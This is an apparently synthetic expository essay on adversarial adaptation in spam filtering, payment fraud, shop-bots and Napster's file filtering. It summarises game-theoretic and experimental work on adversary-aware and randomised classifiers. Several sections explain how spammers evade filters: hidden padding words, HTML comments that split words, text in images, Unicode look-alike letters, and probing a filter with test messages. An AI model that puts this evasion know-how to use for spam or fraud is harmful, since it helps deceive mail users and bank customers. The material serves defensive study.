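# How Attackers and Defenders Adapt to Each Other: Spam, Payment Fraud, Shop-Bots and File Sharing Compared

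## Four contests and the pattern they share

Adversarial adaptation is the process in which two parties with opposed aims keep changing their methods in response to each other. In email spam, for example, filter makers design filters to recognise unwanted messages, spammers learn to write messages that the filters miss, and the filter makers then revise the filters. Writers on security, fraud and copyright often call this an arms race.

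In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (SIGKDD Explorations, 2003), Tom Fawcett complained that data mining researchers treated spam detection as a fixed exercise in sorting texts. He wanted them to study it "in vivo", on a live account where mail arrives month after month and a person depends on the result. There they would meet an opponent who reacts. He thought such opponents were common, writing that co-evolving abilities often appear when some intelligent, adaptive parties seek access to a resource while others try to block them.

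Three neutral terms describe any such contest. The contested resource is what the two sides fight over. The seeking side wants access to it, and the blocking side restricts that access.

### The four cases

In email spam, the resource is email readers' attention. Advertisers and swindlers seek it, and mail providers and filter makers block them. Early spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so a simple filter could discard it by reading only the header. When filters began to scan the body for words such as "viagra", senders wrote "v.ia.g.ra", which people can read easily but a word-matching program misses.

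In payment fraud the resource is money. Thieves try to get it through other people's accounts, and the banks and other companies that run the accounts try to block them. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes an early example, the "cloning" of mobile phones. Phones of the time broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. Thieves picked these up with fairly cheap equipment and programmed them into another phone, whose calls were then billed to the victim. Phone companies began to ask for a PIN before each call, but the phones broadcast the PIN unencrypted too, and thieves with better equipment could get it. Fawcett and Provost put credit card fraud in the same class as cloning because in both, the thief's use of an account is added to the owner's normal use.

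Shop-bots are programs that visit online shops and compare their prices. The contested resource is price information, which shoppers want and which merchants who would rather not compete on price alone try to withhold. Simpler shop-bots read a page using rules written for that shop's layout, so a merchant can break them by rearranging the page. Fawcett says that both sides keep improving, but he names no merchants and gives no dates for either side's moves, so this is the least documented of his four cases.

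In file sharing the resource is copyrighted music and film, which people try to swap while record labels and studios try to block them. An early exchange followed a US court's order that Napster, the pioneering song-swapping service, keep the record companies' songs off its index. Napster (2001) told the court that by 5 March it had a filter that checked the name of every file against a list of forbidden names as each user logged in. Users renamed their files. A record-industry filing in Tech Insider's *New Filing Details Napster Failure to Comply with Court Order* listed searches that still worked, including "Elivs" for Elvis and "enniferJ opezL", a Pig Latin version of Jennifer Lopez. By 3 April, according to Napster's third compliance report (2001), the company had started to match on keywords, block searches as well as files, and threaten to close the accounts of users who disguised file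 names. *Napster Unveils New Software*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that in the summer Napster replaced its old program with one that identified recordings by their sound.

A year after Fawcett's paper, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave a longer list of such domains. It includes all four of his and adds counter-terrorism, aerial surveillance, computer intrusion detection and web search. In intrusion detection, new attacks get round the defences that stopped old ones. In web search, site owners manipulate pages and links to rise in the rankings, and search engines change their formulas to push them back down. The long list makes the pattern look general, but each domain gets only about a line, and a camouflaged military target and a web page full of planted links share little beyond the abstract description.

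### Classifiers and their two errors

Defenders in these contests do much of their blocking with classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate", usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Its errors are either false positives, which are legitimate items that it blocks, or false negatives, which are harmful items that it lets through.

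Fawcett argues that false positives are far worse than false negatives in email filtering, because a false negative irritates the reader for a second or two, while a false positive can destroy an important message without anyone knowing that it existed. He cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who held that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to go through the spam folder themselves.

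A short calculation shows how this limits a filter's strictness. Suppose that the filter estimates a probability p that a message is spam. Letting the message through has an expected cost of p × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of a false negative. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP), where C(FP) is the cost of a false positive. Blocking is the cheaper choice only when

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

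If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, a ratio Fawcett uses for illustration, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. At a hundred to one, the threshold is 99 percent. One early filter that Fawcett cites used 99.9 percent, which implies a ratio of 999 to one. Nobody knew the true ratio, and Fawcett doubted that there was a single one, because only the mailbox's owner can say how much harm losing a message would do.

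This helps the sender, because a message can look like spam and still get through. If the filter blocks only messages with odds of at least ten to one of being spam, the sender only has to bring its estimate down to 90 percent.

Other defenders face the same trade-off between catching abuse and flagging innocent activity. Fawcett and Provost could not build a classifier that caught a useful share of cloned accounts from single phone calls without raising an unacceptable number of false alarms, so they judged each account on a whole day's calls. Napster's keyword rule blocked any file whose name contained, for example, both "Jimi" and "Purple", whether or not it was the Hendrix song. The rule caught more disguised names but also blocked some innocent files.

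### Concept drift and co-evolution

Only some of the changes in spam have to do with filters. Concept drift is any change over time in the data that reach a classifier, whatever its cause. In April 2003 merchants began to sell packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". They advertised them mainly by spam, in such volume that the New York Times reported on the campaign. It died down quickly, and within months few of the words peculiar to it were of much use for spotting spam. A filter trained before April would have had no examples of these messages, but the campaign would have come and gone in the same way if nobody had been filtering mail.

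Fawcett found more drift of this sort in one archive of spam from 2002. Words such as "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary", typical of a well-known advance-payment swindle, surged together in a single week, and "christmas" surged late in the year. The proportion of spam also changed, ranging from 32 to 90 percent of one user's daily mail over one month. Fawcett calculated that, if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, this swing covers nearly half the range of conditions over which one might compare two filters, so the better filter one week could be the worse one the next.

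Spammers had no reason to write "V.ia.g.ra" until filters began looking for "viagra". Filter makers responded by stripping out stray punctuation and bogus formatting code before reading a message, and some counted the stripped material as further evidence of spam. Senders knew that many filters weigh words statistically, so they began padding their messages with ordinary English. This exchange is an example of co-evolution, in which changes on each side cause changes on the other. One way to test for it is to ask whether a change would have happened if the other side had not changed.

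Some cases fall in between. Spam for the Nigerian swindle declined quickly once the police arrested the people behind it, so defenders did cause the decline. But the senders who disappeared had not adapted, and other people kept circulating variants of the message.

Dalvi and colleagues point out that learning methods built for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier. Such methods can track changes that would happen anyway, but cannot represent the new disguises that a new filter will provoke. The paper therefore models the contest as a game.

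### The biological source

The idea of co-evolution comes from biology, and two papers from the 1970s did much to shape it. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long the group had already lasted. That is odd if species steadily become better adapted. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) recounts his explanation that other species counter each improvement, so all of them must keep changing and none gets ahead on average. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. Other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but the broader idea, that conflict between species drives change even when the physical environment stays the same, has been very influential.

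Dawkins and Krebs described the mechanism in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in predators changes the pressures on their prey, and the prey evolve a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, it can become a runaway escalation. The side under stronger pressure may pull ahead, which they called the life-dinner principle because a rabbit that loses the chase loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch it loses only a meal.

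They also considered how such races end. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle into a state that suits each of them, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle forever. Fawcett writes of a "perpetual" arms race and Dalvi and colleagues of a "never-ending game". Both assume the last outcome without arguing for it. But Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which bacteria and the viruses that infect them escalated for a long period and then stopped, apparently because resistance had become too great a burden on the bacteria. After that, new types kept replacing old ones, but neither resistance nor infectivity increased.

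Biologists also disagree about how much proof the word "coevolution" requires. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don't ask "When is it coevolution?" — ask "How is it coevolution?"* (2023) traces the strict usage to a 1980 letter by Daniel Janzen, who required that one population change in response to a trait of another, and that the other then respond to that change. Later writers made the test stricter. Even yuccas and the moths that pollinate them, which depend on each other almost completely, fail the strictest version because nobody has measured selection in both directions. The essay proposes relaxing the definition.

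Janzen's standard, that each side must respond to the other, is the more useful one for comparing contests between people, and Fawcett's cases meet it unevenly. His spam examples show responses from both sides. Napster's April report does the same for file sharing, because it links new filter rules to the tricks that prompted them. Users had been adding digits to words, as in "All2 Along2 the2 Watchtower2", so the filter now treated digits as separate words. In phone cloning, there are at least three moves: cloners copied the numbers that phones broadcast, carriers added PINs, and cloners cracked the PINs. For shop-bots, mutual adaptation has so far only been asserted.

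The analogy with evolution is imperfect because genetic variation is blind and selection keeps what happens to work, whereas people can study the other side and plan. For example, Napster's users posted advice on its own bulletin boards about getting around its filter, until the company began to look for such posts and delete them.

### Who attacks and who defends

The terms "attacker" and "defender" fit a card thief and a bank well enough, but they fit a shopper and a merchant badly. A shopper who uses a program to compare prices attacks nobody, and a merchant who hides prices from that program is protecting a commercial advantage.

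In file sharing, the same party can be both attacker and defender. The Los Angeles Times' *The Piracy Arms Race* (2005) profiled two men on opposite sides. Val Thomas was the technical chief of Overpeer, which the entertainment industry paid to fill file-sharing networks with fake songs and films. Its software let one computer pass for more than 10,000 users. Jed McCaleb led the programmers of eDonkey, one of the targeted networks, which kept fakes out by verifying each segment of a file as it downloaded. Under copyright law the people copying songs were the wrongdoers and the record labels were the injured party, but on the network the labels' contractor was attacking and eDonkey's programmers were defending. Napster's position in 2001 was stranger still, since it was blocking its own customers under a court order while the record companies accused it of barely trying.

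The terms "seeking side" and "blocking side" avoid the problem because they distinguish who wants access from who restricts it, without implying who is in the right.

Fawcett introduced his four contests in a single paragraph of a paper about something else, so it is still unclear whether they follow one pattern. If they do, the same moves should recur in each, and knowing how one contest went should help predict which side gains in another and whether the exchange ever stops. If each contest depended mainly on its own particulars, such as a court order or the design of a phone, then the common description explains little about them, even though it is true of all four.

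The other question is whether the pattern applies to machine learning. Fawcett thought it did. He expected more and more systems built from data to face people who react to them, and he suggested countermeasures such as concealing a filter's methods. But while spam filters are often learned classifiers, PINs, rearranged shop pages and injunctions are not. How much we can learn from the older contests about attacks on learned systems depends on how much of each contest took place inside a classifier rather than around it.

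## The contest as a game between a filter and a sender who adapts

The model of Dalvi and colleagues has two players, a filter maker and a sender of spam. The filter maker trains a filter on a sample of mail. The sender studies the filter and alters messages to get past it, and the filter maker responds with a second filter built for the altered messages. Each response is the best available. The model leaves out police, courts and everything else outside the classifier. This simplification makes it possible to calculate exactly when a disguise is worth the sender's effort and how much of the damage the filter maker can undo.

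### The payoffs and the score

In the spam experiments, the filter maker gains 1 for every message the filter sorts correctly and loses 1 for every spam message that gets through. The filter maker loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the run. The sender gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one the filter blocks.

The sender also incurs a penalty for disguising a message. Each change to a feature of the message, such as adding or replacing a word, has its own penalty, and these add up to the total for the disguise. The penalties mostly represent how much the changes weaken the message as an advertisement, though they can also be monetary.

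The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, the usual choice for spam at the time. It learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. A word that is twice as common in spam adds log 2, about 0.7, to a message's score, and a word that is twice as common in legitimate mail takes 0.7 off. The method is "naive" because it adds up the words as if they occurred independently of one another. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam:

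log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here x is the message and xᵢ is its i-th feature, for instance whether it contains the word "free".

The filter blocks a message when its score passes a threshold, which again depends on how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. A correct decision earns 1, so if the penalty is 10 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative, those errors leave the filter 11 and 2 worse off than a correct decision would. Blocking is then the better choice when the probability of spam is above 11/13, about 85 percent. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, the probability must be above 99.8 percent.

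### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a message scores 3.0 above the threshold. The sender knows some innocent words, each of which costs 1 to add and lowers the score by 1.2. The sender needs three of them, which cost 3 in total and leave the message 0.6 below the threshold. If getting through is worth 20, the sender adds the words and gains 17. If it is worth only 2, the sender leaves the message as it is and the filter blocks it.

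Words differ in how much they burden the sender and how much they affect the score, so the sender has to find the combination that closes the gap with the least burden. This is a form of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to make an efficient search possible. When every added word is equally burdensome, the sender can add the most innocent words first until the message passes.

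In this example, a filter maker can also defeat a disguise without recognising it, by making it unprofitable. If each innocent word cost 7 instead of 1, three words would cost 21, more than the 20 that success is worth, and the sender would not bother. Cutting the value of success to 2 would have the same effect. So would a filter that separates spam more sharply. If it scored a message 25 above the threshold, the sender would need 21 words, which at 1 each would again cost more than success is worth. Only this last change requires a better classifier.

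Penalties also change what an attacker can expect to gain. *Strategic classification* is the study of people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds auditors who catch some of the fakes, and shows that the chance of being caught and the loss on being caught affect behaviour only through their product. Catching one faker in ten and imposing a loss of 100 deters as much as catching one in two and imposing a loss of 20, although the two policies can differ in their effect on overall welfare. Penalties are more useful against fraud than against spam, because a spammer whose message lands in the junk folder usually loses only that message.

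### The filter maker's reply

The filter maker knows that the sender will choose the cheapest disguise, and can therefore work backwards. When a message y arrives, the new filter no longer uses the probability that a spammer would have written y. It uses the probability that a spammer would have written something that ends up as y:

Once the sender adapts, the probability that a spam message reaches the filter as y is P′(y | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + P(y | spam), where P is the distribution before the sender adapts. The sum covers every message x whose easiest disguise is y, and the last term is included only if the sender would have sent y unaltered.

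The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, since the model assumes that honest correspondents do not react to the filter.

To continue the example, suppose there are only three innocent words, and each occurs in half of all legitimate mail. For each to lower the score by 1.2, it must occur in about 23 percent of spam. The old filter scores a message containing all three words 0.6 below the threshold and lets it through. But a spammer could have started with any of the eight possible selections of these words, from none to all three, and added the rest. In spam, leaving out one of these words is about 3.3 times as likely as including it. The eight possibilities together are therefore about 81 times (4.3 cubed) as probable as starting with all three words. This adds log 81, or 4.4, to the score, which rises to 3.8 above the threshold, and the new filter blocks the message.

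By the same reasoning, the new filter lets through the message without the three words. A sender who follows the model would never send it, so the formula gives it zero probability of being spam. This helps legitimate mail that happens to look like raw spam, and Dalvi and colleagues give it as the reason the sender's manipulations can reduce false positives. But a lazy spammer who skipped the disguise would also get through, because the filter is the best reply only to a sender who follows the model.

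### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They trained on nine tenths of the mail and tested on the remaining tenth, ten times. In one version, the sender could add words, and each added word subtracted 1 from the sender's reward of 20, so the sender would add at most 20. In another, the sender could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and each replacement also subtracted 1. The table gives the number of spam messages, out of 481, that each filter missed.

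| Filter | Sender | Missed, penalty 10 | Missed, penalty 100 | Missed, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | No disguise | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Adds words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adversary-aware | Adds words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Uses synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Adversary-aware | Uses synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter. The adversary-aware filter performed almost exactly as well as the plain one had before the spam was disguised. It blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the plain filter had blocked two at the lowest penalty. A third version, which measured the sender's effort in characters, gave nearly the same result.

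The adversary-aware filter recovered less well from synonyms than from added words. With a penalty of 10, it still missed 164 messages, about a third of the spam, and blocked one legitimate message. This is probably because a synonym removes the telltale word, while added words leave the original sales pitch in place, so the filter maker only has to discount them.

The average payoff understates the attack's effect. With the penalty at 10, the plain filter averaged 0.93 per message on undisguised mail, out of a possible 1. It still averaged 0.66 when it stopped no spam, because five in six messages were legitimate. On a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the same attacks reduced its average payoff to below zero.

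More recently, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, also modelled the sender but did not use naive Bayes. Their modelled sender makes each spam message look legitimate while keeping it close to the original. When several alterations suit the sender equally well, they train the filter against the one that is worst for it. They trained filters on 500 messages from one of four public collections, including Ling-Spam, and tested them on all four. In all eight comparisons, these filters had higher average accuracy across the four collections than ordinary ones. For example, with one of the two training methods, filters trained on Ling-Spam averaged 75.0 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for ordinary filters.

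Some of the ordinary filters failed badly on unfamiliar mail. One trained on a 2007 collection sorted only 16.6 percent of Ling-Spam correctly. That is almost exactly the share of spam in Ling-Spam, so the filter must have been calling nearly everything spam. Its counterpart with a modelled sender managed 50.5 percent, which is still useless, and did slightly worse than the ordinary filter on the 2007 mail. The four collections are fixed archives, so none of the senders were reacting to these filters. Cao and colleagues therefore have evidence that modelling a sender helps a filter handle unfamiliar mail, but none yet about a real sender who adapts to the filter.

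### Why the repeated game never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the sender trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised the spam to get past that model, and the filter maker then responded. The adversary-aware filter did better than the plain one in every round, but the game never settled, and the filter maker's average payoff alternated between two values.

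The cause was a set of innocent words that went in and out of use. In one round the sender pads the spam with the most innocent words available. These words are now common in spam, so the next model no longer scores them as innocent, and the sender switches to others. The original words become rare in spam again, so the model after that scores them as innocent, and the sender goes back to them. The cycle repeats every two rounds.

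This endless cycle is the last of the endings that Dawkins and Krebs listed for arms races, and it does not require either side to improve. Such cycles also occur outside spam. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas and Lugosi, 2026) studies two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which the players take turns choosing the best reply to each other. In these games, play often cycles through the same strategies forever instead of settling at a pure Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone, and it is pure if neither player chooses at random.

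Even where an equilibrium exists, taking turns may not lead to it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that alternating best replies can fail to converge in a simple game between a classifier and an attacker, even though the equilibrium classifier is unique. The oscillation on Ling-Spam is therefore weak evidence that spam contests have no stable state, because it may have occurred only because each side was responding to the other's last move.

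### What a sender can learn by testing the filter

The results so far rest on strong assumptions. They assume that each player knows the other's payoffs, that the sender knows the exact score the filter gives every word, and that nobody has tampered with the training mail. In the first round the sender expects an ordinary filter, and in the repeated game the sender keeps modelling the filter as naive Bayes even after the filter maker has switched to something else. Dalvi and colleagues tested this last simplification and found that the sender's naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the real filter. They also assume a single sender, though real filters face many.

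According to *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), many later game models have a different weakness. They require the adversary only to evade the classifier, even if the altered data are no longer useful, and a classifier trained against such data performs worse. The penalties in the 2004 model were meant to prevent this, though a flat penalty of 1 per word is a crude measure of how much the changes weaken a sales pitch.

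The least realistic assumption is that the sender knows the filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assume that the sender has an account behind the filter, which any spammer could arrange. The sender mails test messages to the account and sees which ones arrive. The sender starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts, and tries to find a version of the spam that gets through with few changes. This does not require reconstructing the whole filter.

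A linear filter, such as naive Bayes, adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, the sender needs to change only the one that lowers the score most relative to its cost. The sender can find that feature by changing each one in turn until the filter's decision flips, and can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

Words are harder, because a word is either in the message or not. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a sender can find a disguise that needs few changes without solving that problem. The sender starts from the legitimate message and treats every word in which it differs from the spam as a change. The sender undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each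 reversal if the message still passes, and then looks for two changes that one new change could replace.

When neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would have to do more to get the message past the filter than some two of the current changes combined, and the sender would already have swapped those two for it.

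Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set to block 10 percent of legitimate mail. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack on naive Bayes took 261,000 test messages and changed 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 test messages and changed 34. A maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but sets its weights differently, was easier to beat, taking about 10,000 test messages and 12 changes with the short list. In every combination, the median disguise changed at most 17 percent more words than the best possible one, and the worst changed 50 percent more.

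These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start. In 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against the other filter, the sender never found a single word that changed the decision. Lowd and Meek thought a real sender could usually get round this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

Ten thousand messages is a small number for a bulk spammer, but a mail provider might notice if they all arrived at one account. Lowd and Meek suggest on their conference poster that the sender run the tests in parallel. Time is the harder problem, because the provider may retrain the filter before the tests are finished. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what a sender learns about a filter will still be useful later.

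### Randomised thresholds

A small example shows what the alternating filter lacked. Suppose the sender has two lists of innocent words, A and B, and the filter maker distrusts only one at a time. If the filter maker distrusts A, the sender uses B. The filter maker then distrusts B, and the sender goes back to A. The only stable arrangement is for each side to choose between the lists at random with equal chances, because then neither has a pattern to exploit.

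In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) model a user as an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses how much to take and keeps it either way, but pays a fixed cost c_d if caught. The defender loses what the attacker gains and pays c_fa for every false alarm. The authors allow any kind of classifier and find that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag everyone whose behaviour would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. In most cases, the defender has to pick the threshold at random.

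Two formulas describe the equilibrium, apart from some adjustment at the ends of the range:

- The defender sets the threshold at reward level rᵢ with probability (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d.
- The attacker takes rᵢ with probability [(1 − p) / p] × (c_fa / c_d) × P_N(rᵢ), where P_N(rᵢ) is the share of ordinary users whose behaviour corresponds to rᵢ.

Each formula makes the other side indifferent. Under the first, if the attacker goes one step further, the extra reward exactly equals the extra risk of detection times the loss from being detected. Under the second, if the defender flags one more level of behaviour, the gain from catching attackers at that level exactly equals the losses from false alarms. An attacker who follows the second formula imitates ordinary users, but only those at the profitable end of the range.

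Dritsoula and colleagues give a numerical case in which a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times. Ordinary users average 20 accesses, and one user in five is an attacker. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. In the solution, the defender never flags anyone with 23 accesses or fewer. The defender picks each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and flags nobody the remaining 36 percent of the time. The attacker then expects the same payoff, 23, from any number of accesses between 23 and 100. An attacker who makes 24 accesses gains 24 but has a 1/120 chance of losing 120, and one who makes 100 gains 100 but has a 77/120 chance of losing 120.

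A fixed threshold at 24 would restrain the attacker equally well, since anyone who went above 23 would be caught. But it would also flag about 19 percent of ordinary users, whereas the random threshold flags less than 0.5 percent. Random thresholds are valuable in this model because they deter attackers with far fewer false positives. They catch only about 2 percent of attackers in this case, because most attackers stay close to the safe limit.

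The defender's random strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff, however well or badly the attacker plays. In another example, the defender begins to use a second feature, the proportion of a user's attempted connections that fail. The defender does best while the attacker is unaware of the change, and loses most of the gain once the attacker adapts.

The model assumes that an attacker keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say this is wrong for ordinary email spam, since nobody sees a message that the filter has blocked. The assumption fits a malicious app better, because the app has already done some harm by the time the store removes it.

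### Card fraud and unknown attackers

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, removed that restriction and another one. In their model a detected attack can earn any amount, including nothing, and the defender does not know which of several types of attacker is present. For each type i, the defender chooses G_i, the most that such an attacker can expect to gain. The chance of flagging an item v is then the smallest that holds every type to its limit:

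π(v) = the largest of 0 and (Uᵢ − G_i) / (Uᵢ + Dᵢ) over all types i,

where Uᵢ is what the attacker gains from v if the defender misses it and Dᵢ is what the attacker loses if the defender detects it. To apply the rule, the defender draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and flags the item if π(v) is at least that large. The defender can learn the limits from labelled examples and has only one number to find for each type of attacker, however many features the data contain.

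They tested the method on 284,807 European card transactions from September 2013, of which 0.172 percent were fraudulent. They assumed a single type of thief, who gains the amount of the purchase if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. The rule then flags a purchase of amount A with probability π = 1 − G/A if A is above G, and never flags smaller purchases. When a false alarm cost the bank 0.6 percent of the purchase, the rule flagged €700 purchases about 90 percent of the time. G was therefore about €70, so a thief could expect to gain about €70 from any purchase of at least that amount. When a false alarm cost 7.4 percent, the rule flagged €700 purchases about 10 percent of the time, so G was about €630.

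Roussillon and Loiseau used simulated fraud for this test. They took the legitimate purchases and the proportion of fraud from the data, but replaced the recorded frauds with the thief of their model. They describe the payoffs as a simple illustration, not something ready for a bank to use. The payoffs set the cost of a false alarm at 0.6 percent of the purchase, which leaves out the customers a bank would soon lose if it refused nine in ten purchases of €700. The shape of the rule does carry over. Suspicion rises gradually with the amount at stake, and no purchase size is the obvious best choice for a thief.

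### Announcing the odds and hiding the classifier

Fawcett suggested that filter makers conceal their methods. The equilibrium results point to the option of publishing the method and leaving only the outcome of a random draw unknown. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares the two approaches. An organisation announces that it will judge each applicant with one of two classifiers, chosen by a coin toss at the moment of decision.

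Suppose that acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, that fooling either of two classifiers costs 1.2, and that fooling both costs 2.4. If the applicant knows which classifier will be used, cheating earns 0.8. If a coin toss decides, fooling one classifier gives only a half chance of acceptance, worth 1, which is less than it costs. Fooling both costs more than acceptance is worth, so the applicant does not cheat.

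Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees, which are classifiers that work through a series of yes-or-no questions, on three sets of data. They measured accuracy after applicants had cheated wherever it benefited them. The best pair beat the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on the same card-fraud data, 8 on consumer-credit data and 15 on housing data, depending on how hard it was to cheat. When cheating was very hard nobody did it, and when it was very easy everyone did, so the coin toss made no difference in either case. Adding a third or fourth tree helped little.

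They then hid a single tree from the applicants, who knew the candidate trees but not which one was in use. The applicants pooled reports of past decisions, 5 percent of them wrong. At first the hidden tree did at least as well as the announced pair. On the card-fraud data, its accuracy fell within 100 reports to what it would have been if the organisation had published the tree, which was below the pair's accuracy. The applicants needed far fewer observations than the 10,000 or more in Lowd and Meek's experiments because they were choosing among known candidates, while the spammer had to learn about each word separately. The pair kept its advantage because past reports cannot predict the next coin toss.

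Hiding the draw is not always best. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) concerns an organisation that must learn its classifier while people are already altering their data in response. Earlier work had shown that, if the organisation keeps each draw secret until people have responded, the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of cases. If it reveals the draw first, the extra errors per case can shrink towards zero. Geary and Gouk's result answers a different question, because they assume that the organisation already has representative data and knows what cheating costs. A spam filter maker has to learn from mail that senders have already disguised, so its situation is in some respects closer to the one in the 2026 paper.

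Randomisation also has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't reflect. Two people with identical records can receive different decisions, and if one tree accepts an honest applicant and the other rejects them, the outcome depends on the coin toss. Geary and Gouk add that the announcement deters cheating only if the organisation draws at random as promised, which may require an outside audit or a source of randomness that the public can check.

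## Disguise and detection: how spam and spam filters changed each other

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, every word that a sender adds to a message weakens it as an advertisement, so too much disguise can make the message not worth sending. Real senders got around this limit by changing a message's code without changing the sales pitch that the recipient sees. A filter processes the code, while the recipient sees the page that a mail program displays from it. Many of the best-known spam tricks exploit this gap, and filter makers have spent more than twenty years gradually closing it.

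### Broken words and hidden padding

Early filters relied on hand-written rules. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has several hundred of them, as Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) explain in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. Each rule checks for one feature of a message and carries a score. The program adds the scores of the matching rules and classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. One rule matches four misspellings of "Viagra", among them "Vagira" and "Viaggra", so a sender can get past it by using a different misspelling.

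Besides adding punctuation, senders broke up telltale words with HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that mail programs do not display. Fawcett gives an example where three comments full of random characters split "Click here" into four pieces. The recipient sees an ordinary link, but a program that searches the code for "click here" misses the phrase unless it first removes the comments. Legitimate senders have no reason to put a comment inside a word, so some filters counted the comments against a message.

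Filters that learn word frequencies, such as naive Bayes, made misspelling less useful. They can learn from labelled mail that "Viaegra" occurs only in spam, without anyone writing a rule for it. The misspelling may then be stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, which a pharmacist might use. Senders could still pad their messages with innocent words, which they hid from the reader, for example by setting the font size to zero. A sender can add hundreds of hidden words without weakening the advertisement.

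These tricks are still in use. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 386 phishing emails, messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money. People in France had reported them to Signal Spam in 2024. About 15 percent contained hidden passages of meaningful text, some of it from news articles and Wikipedia. About 15 percent contained long invisible strings of random characters, and 4 percent had words split by HTML tags. Malformed HTML appeared in 29 percent, but those messages tended to get higher spam scores from SpamAssassin, so the trick probably hurt the sender against that filter.

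### Pictures of text and look-alike letters

A sender can also put the whole message into a picture, which leaves a text filter almost nothing to analyze. Filter makers can respond with optical character recognition, which extracts text from images, but running it on every message takes a lot of computing.

Estimates of how common this trick is differ widely. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) found image attachments in fewer than 5 percent of messages throughout an archive of 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013. Dalmiere and colleagues found text inside images in 47 percent of their phishing emails, and those messages tended to get lower SpamAssassin scores. The archive came from decoy addresses that receive whatever spammers send, while the French sample came from people who had seen the messages and reported them, so the difference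 does not mean that the trick became ten times as common. If image messages get past filters more often, they will be overrepresented in such reports.

Spammers disguise words with look-alike letters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts its own number. Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, describes a message in his spam folder with the subject "Check Your Account" written in characters meant for mathematical formulas. They look like bold letters to a person but are unrelated symbols to a program. Filter makers cannot simply list the variants, because if each of the 15 letters in "congratulations" has only three look-alikes, the word has 4¹⁵, or about a billion, possible spellings.

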